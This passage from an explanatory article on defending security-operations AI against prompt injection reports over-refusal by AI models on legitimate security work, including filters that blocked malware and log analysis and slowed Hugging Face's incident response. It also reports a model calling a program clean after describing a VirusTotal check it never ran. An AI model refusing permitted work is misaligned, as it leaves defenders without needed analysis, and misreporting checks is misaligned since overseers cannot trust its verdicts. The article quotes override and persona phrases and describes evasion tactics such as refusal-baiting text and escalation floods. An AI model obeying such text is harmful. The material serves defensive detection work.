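- Abuse of legitimate functions means asking a model for something it can normally do, such as writing code, for a harmful purpose.
- Suspicious patterns include reused templates and disguised characters.
- Abnormal outputs are signs in the model's answer, such as a leaked password or system prompt.

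An injection in a log belongs mainly to the first category. Someone who asks a chatbot to write malware may be hostile but isn't overriding anyone's instructions. Abnormal outputs could also help a SOC, because a strange answer from the analyst model may be the first sign of an injection that the detector missed.

Roccia also built NOVA, an open-source framework for searching chat and agent logs. Its rules resemble those of YARA, a format that analysts use to describe malware, and can combine three tests: keywords, similarity in meaning to a sample sentence, and a question put to a language model. One rule that dogesec reproduces is for finding requests to write a program that takes commands over a network. It matches if the text contains the word "socket" and passes either the similarity test or the language model test. A SOC could therefore run the keyword test first, since it takes little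 compute, but would then never run the other tests on a request that avoids the keyword. According to NOVA's package page, users should expect bugs and incomplete features.

To share such findings, dogesec encoded them in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. The encoding stores the prompt as one object and the analyst's interpretation as another, with a category and a confidence score. An analyst can then revise the interpretation without altering the recorded text. This is a good basis for separating text from motive, but the interpretation has only one confidence score. A recipient who sees a score of 85 can't tell whether the analyst was sure that the text was an injection or that its author was hostile.

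This first version matched prompts exactly, so an attacker could evade it by rewording a prompt. In a follow-up, dogesec put a whole NOVA rule inside each STIX indicator and took the prompts from PromptIntel, Roccia's public catalogue. The sample record lists an "anonymous researcher" as the threat actor and has an average rating of zero because nobody had rated it. The proposed conversion would create a threat actor with that name and give the indicator a confidence of zero. A SOC that imported the feed without checking it could treat a researcher as an attacker or ignore a good rule.

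### Splunk's rule for Bedrock prompts

Amazon's Bedrock service lets companies use AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, inside their own applications. Splunk (2026) announced a set of detection rules for Claude on Bedrock in August. One of them, *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection*, searches logged prompts for five groups of phrases.

| Group | What it looks for | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
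| Override | An order to ignore, disregard or forget instructions, rules or context | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Known jailbreak terms, or a demand for no restrictions | Yes |
| Probe | A request to reveal the system prompt or instructions | Yes |
| Persona | Phrases such as "you are now" or "pretend to be" | No |
| Weak | Phrases such as "you must", "from now on" or "act as" | No |

A prompt also matches if it contains phrases from any two groups. A match in the persona or weak group alone is therefore not enough, but a single phrase can match both. A request to "act as if you were a customer" does this, so the rule counts one observation twice. A reminder not to "forget the rules" matches the override group, which is enough by itself.

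Splunk warns in the rule's description that the phrases are common in system prompts, role-play and creative writing, and that a match alone is not evidence of an attack. The rule is therefore a hunting search, which produces a list for analysts to explore. It is off by default and runs once an hour when enabled. It does not create findings or risk events, unlike the other Splunk rule mentioned earlier, whose matches receive a risk score.

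CraftedSignal's *Detection of Potential Prompt Injection in AWS Bedrock Claude* likewise calls this kind of detection a hunting signal rather than a high-fidelity alert. It gives nearly the same reasons as Splunk, so it is probably not an independent assessment. Neither source publishes a count of false matches, but their conclusion is consistent with the earlier calculation for rare attacks.

Both recommend looking at the conversation around a match. A match is more suspicious if the phrase came from a retrieved document rather than the user, if a request for secret data follows it, or if the same user keeps trying after a refusal. Soto's *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* describes the rule as targeting embedded instructions that conflict with the application's system prompt. The published search doesn't check for that conflict, so the analyst has to.

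### The same rule on telemetry

Every text in Bedrock's logs is a prompt, so the rule has to separate normal instructions to a model from abnormal ones. In a user-agent field, any instruction to a model is abnormal. A phrase such as "you must" could therefore be worth a look in a user agent, but it is of little use to an analyst in a chat log, or in tickets and threat reports, which may quote whole prompts.

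The rule would also miss much of what matters there. FRUITSHELL's claim to generate prime numbers would match none of the five groups, and neither would the sentence in Record B unless it includes one of the listed phrases. The rule best covers direct overrides, which did little harm in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment.

The account listed beside a match may also not belong to the person who wrote the phrase. Bedrock records which account called the model, and the rule lists that account. If a SOC runs its analyst model on Bedrock and an outsider gets an override phrase into a log line, the SOC's own software will send the phrase in a prompt, and the rule will list the SOC's service account as the user. To find the outsider, the SOC has to trace the prompt back to the original log line. Soto also warns that automated accounts behave differently from people and can flood detections with noise.

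Some of the recommended context is also unavailable. An outsider who writes to a log gets no reply, so the SOC can't check whether they tried again after a refusal. It has to use other evidence, such as what the same address did next or whether the text appeared in a record that required a login.

### What to do with a flagged record

How a SOC responds to a detection can matter more than how good the detector is. Suppose the analyst model is the only check on a quiet attack. It would normally notice the attack, but an injection fools it 5% of the time. The SOC adds a detector with 90% recall.

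If the SOC drops every flagged record, an attack goes unnoticed when the detector flags the injection, and also when the detector misses it and the injection fools the model. If the detector catches 90% of injections and 5% of injections fool the model, the probability that the attack goes unnoticed is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%, up from 5% with no screening. The attacker only needs an injection that the detector recognizes, even if it wouldn't fool the model, so better recall makes this attack more reliable.

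If the SOC instead removes the injected passage and passes the rest to the model, the attack goes unnoticed only when the detector misses the injection and the injection then fools the model. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. This assumes the software removes the whole injection and nothing else, which Pandey and Bhujang's scrubber may not have done.

| Response | What the model reads | Main danger |
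|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | Nothing | An attacker can hide an event by adding an injection |
| Strip the text | The rest of the record | The SOC loses evidence unless it keeps the original |
| Label and continue | Everything, marked as untrusted | The model may still obey |
| Send to a person | Depends on the other choices | The record may wait a long time |

Stripping injected text without saving the original destroys the best evidence about its author. Record B would look like an ordinary database attack, and nobody could search other logs for the same sentence. The SOC should save the original before stripping it and leave a placeholder in the model's copy, so anyone reading the model's summary knows something is missing. It should also limit access to the originals, because they can contain secrets. The prompts that Soto examined included database passwords and access keys in readable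 form.

Labelling preserves the whole record, but it did not stop every injection in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. It works better when combined with stripping, to cover the parts of the record that the detector didn't flag. Sending the record to a person is even safer if they read it soon. Until they do, the other checks have to keep running, or attackers could also hide events in the queue.

### A refusal is not a clean verdict

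Sometimes the model gives no verdict. In June 2026 the security company JFrog examined a version of Shai-Hulud that began with text about classified weapons documents, meant to make a model refuse before it reached the malicious code. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports how several models handled the same file in chatbots, through programming interfaces, in a coding agent and on a local machine. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's chatbot found the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer through the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the malware and the planted text.

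In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. Cohen calls a refusal a null result and recommends sending the file to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. ESET, which found the nuclear-weapon comment known as GuardBreaker, also recommends further checks whenever a model produces no output. Software that treats a missing answer as a clean result lets the attacker through before the file has been judged.

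Treating every refusal as an attack would also be wrong. Scale Labs found that models refused 12.2% of conversations in which defenders asked for help with real security work, with rates of 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. Even if planted text always caused a refusal, refusals in malware analysis would be only about three times as likely with it as without it (1 / 0.343). If one file in 100 contained such text, a refusal would raise the probability that a given file contained it from 1% to about 3%. A refusal would be much stronger evidence in log analysis, if the model really almost never refused ordinary logs.

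But that zero doesn't hold for every model. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a test in which models had to decide whether 80,000 log records were real or artificial. In early trials, safety filters blocked Anthropic's Fable in 21 of 31 attempts, although Talos used an account with relaxed limits for security professionals. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, returned output in the wrong format in 15 of 29 attempts. Talos had not planted anything to cause these failures, and in both cases the SOC would have received no usable analysis.

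Refusals have already slowed a real investigation. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

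Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recommends measuring how often a model refuses, and suggests software that detects refusals and sends those prompts to a less restricted model. The two models may interpret the same prompt differently, and the SOC has to maintain both. An attacker who can trigger a refusal can also choose which model reads his file, which helps him if the second is easier to fool, as the freely downloadable Llama 3.3 was in Shah's tests. The fallback model should therefore have no tools that can change anything, and its verdict alone should not close a case.

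A completed answer can also be unreliable. Elastic, a security software maker, warns that a model may call a malicious program clean after describing a VirusTotal result it never looked up. So a "benign" verdict should count only if the answer has the right format, the model received the whole text, and the software's own log shows that the required checks ran. Otherwise the case is unresolved, and the software can retry it once, then try the fallback model, then send it to a person. Cisco Talos points out that waiting for a person may give the attacker time to finish, so an unresolved file should stay in quarantine where practical.

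### How attackers could abuse escalation

An attacker can send 10,000 web requests containing an obvious injection with almost no effort. An analyst who spent five minutes reading each one would need more than 800 hours. ESET mentions a similar danger, that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that require human approval.

The SOC can group duplicates by opening one case for all requests with nearly the same text in the same field, and recording their number and sources. Attackers can use a language model to vary the wording, so the SOC should also group requests by target and time. If one request differs in an important way, such as leading to a successful login when the other 9,999 failed, the software must reopen the group and give that request its own case.

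Rate limits help with floods that grouping misses. A limit should apply to the cases analysts see, not to log collection or other detection rules. Each field or source needs its own limit, or a flood on the public website could use up the time analysts need for internal records. An attacker may try to use the limit to hide one important event. If analysts read 20 random cases out of 10,000, they have only a 0.2% chance of reading that event. The SOC should therefore read the cases with other suspicious evidence first, then a random sample of the rest.

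Attackers can also make someone else look guilty, and this worked on log-reading software long before language models. DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts read login records and automatically blocked addresses that seemed to be attacking. Cid (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, reported that outsiders could put text in the logs that made these programs block any address they chose. In one case they could make the program block every address, including those on its trusted list. The underlying article, dcid.me's *Log injection*, warned that any tool that reads logs could have the same weakness. Fail2ban had the weakness again six years later, according to GCVE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013).

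Those programs mistook attacker-written text for a trustworthy source address. An analyst model can make the same mistake, as models did in LevelBlue's tests. An attacker could also type a colleague's username into a login box, followed by an injection. The log entry would show only that somebody typed the colleague's name. The SOC should take the source from the connection data that its own software recorded, never from free text or the model's summary.

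Even a correctly recorded address may belong to a shared network or to another victim's computer, so a flag should never automatically trigger an address block, an account suspension or an accusation against an employee. If other evidence supports the flag, the SOC can start with a measure that is easy to reverse, such as asking the user to log in again. This caution gives some real attackers more time. The delay matters little on a public web server, where an attacker can change addresses anyway, but it matters more when an intruder is already using an employee's account. The SOC should investigate those cases first.

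Automatic blocking would also give attackers feedback they normally lack. They could send variations of a request, see which ones got through and learn where the threshold is. A SOC can withhold this feedback by giving flagged and unflagged requests the same visible response. It can also keep the scores of unflagged texts, because many slightly different instructions from one source, some just below the threshold, may be better evidence of a determined attacker than any single instruction.

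Corroboration was also important in the Hugging Face case. The company's detection system used language models to sort through its telemetry, and Hugging Face says it found the break-in by correlating several signals. It later had to separate the attacker's real activity from decoys. Activity across several systems is harder to fake than a single flag.

### One policy for three records

An invented policy can combine these measures. It gives the detector the power to add checks but never to remove them.

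1. Save the original record, with the source that the SOC's own software observed.
2. Run the ordinary signatures on the original, whether or not the injection detector flags it.
3. Score each field. If a passage is flagged, replace it with a placeholder in the analyst model's copy, and label the remaining text as untrusted.
4. Let the model summarize and rank the record, but don't let it close a record that a signature or the detector has flagged. Fixed rules can close repetitive alerts, such as scans for pages that don't exist.
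5. Treat refusals, errors and incomplete checks as unresolved.
6. Attach a flag to an existing alert if there is one. Otherwise, send it to a person if it addresses a security model or appears in a record that required a login. Hold the rest as hunting signals, and investigate some at random.
7. Record separately whether the text addresses a model and whether its author seems hostile. Take no automatic action against the apparent source.

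At the threshold of 0.80, the three records have these outcomes:

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | 0.05, no flag | 0.93, flag | 0.90, flag |
| Ordinary signatures | Match | Match | No match |
| What the model reads | The whole request, labelled | The request without the sentence | The ticket without the quotation |
| Who decides | An analyst, because of the signature | An analyst, with the flag attached | An analyst, because the ticket required a login |
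| Likely conclusion | Database attack | Database attack with an attempt to mislead the model | Honest report |

Record A becomes an alert because of the database attack. The low injection score doesn't make the request any safer, so it doesn't affect the decision. The analyst checks whether the database returned anything it shouldn't have. If the SOC already blocks addresses after certain database attacks, it can block this address too, because the signature justifies it.

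Record B creates a single alert. The model never receives the sentence, so it can't follow it, and the analyst has the original. He first checks whether the company has hired someone to test its defences. If not, he searches older logs for the same sentence, because the attack may predate the detector and the analyst model may already have dismissed similar requests. He reopens any it dismissed.

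Sending Record C to a person adds little extra work, because somebody at the help desk would have read the ticket anyway. The analyst looks for the suspicious message in the employee's mailbox. If he finds it, he marks the ticket as a quotation and the employee as harmless, then opens a new case about the message and checks who else received it. If he can't find it, the case remains unresolved, so he phones the employee, since an intruder with a stolen account could answer an email, and checks the account's recent logins. Suspending the account immediately would be a mistake, because employees locked out for reporting attacks will soon stop reporting them.

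The policy would also limit the daily work. In the earlier example of 109 flags a day, 33 were on events that signatures had already matched, so those flags join existing alerts. The other 76 are on events that no signature matched, and grouping may reduce their number. Some go straight to a person under step 6. The SOC can investigate a random share of the rest, so that an intruder can't predict which flags it will check. The earlier estimates of the share needed to deter an intruder with a stolen password ranged from about 6% to 39%, which would be five to 30 flags a day if all 76 were held as hunting signals.
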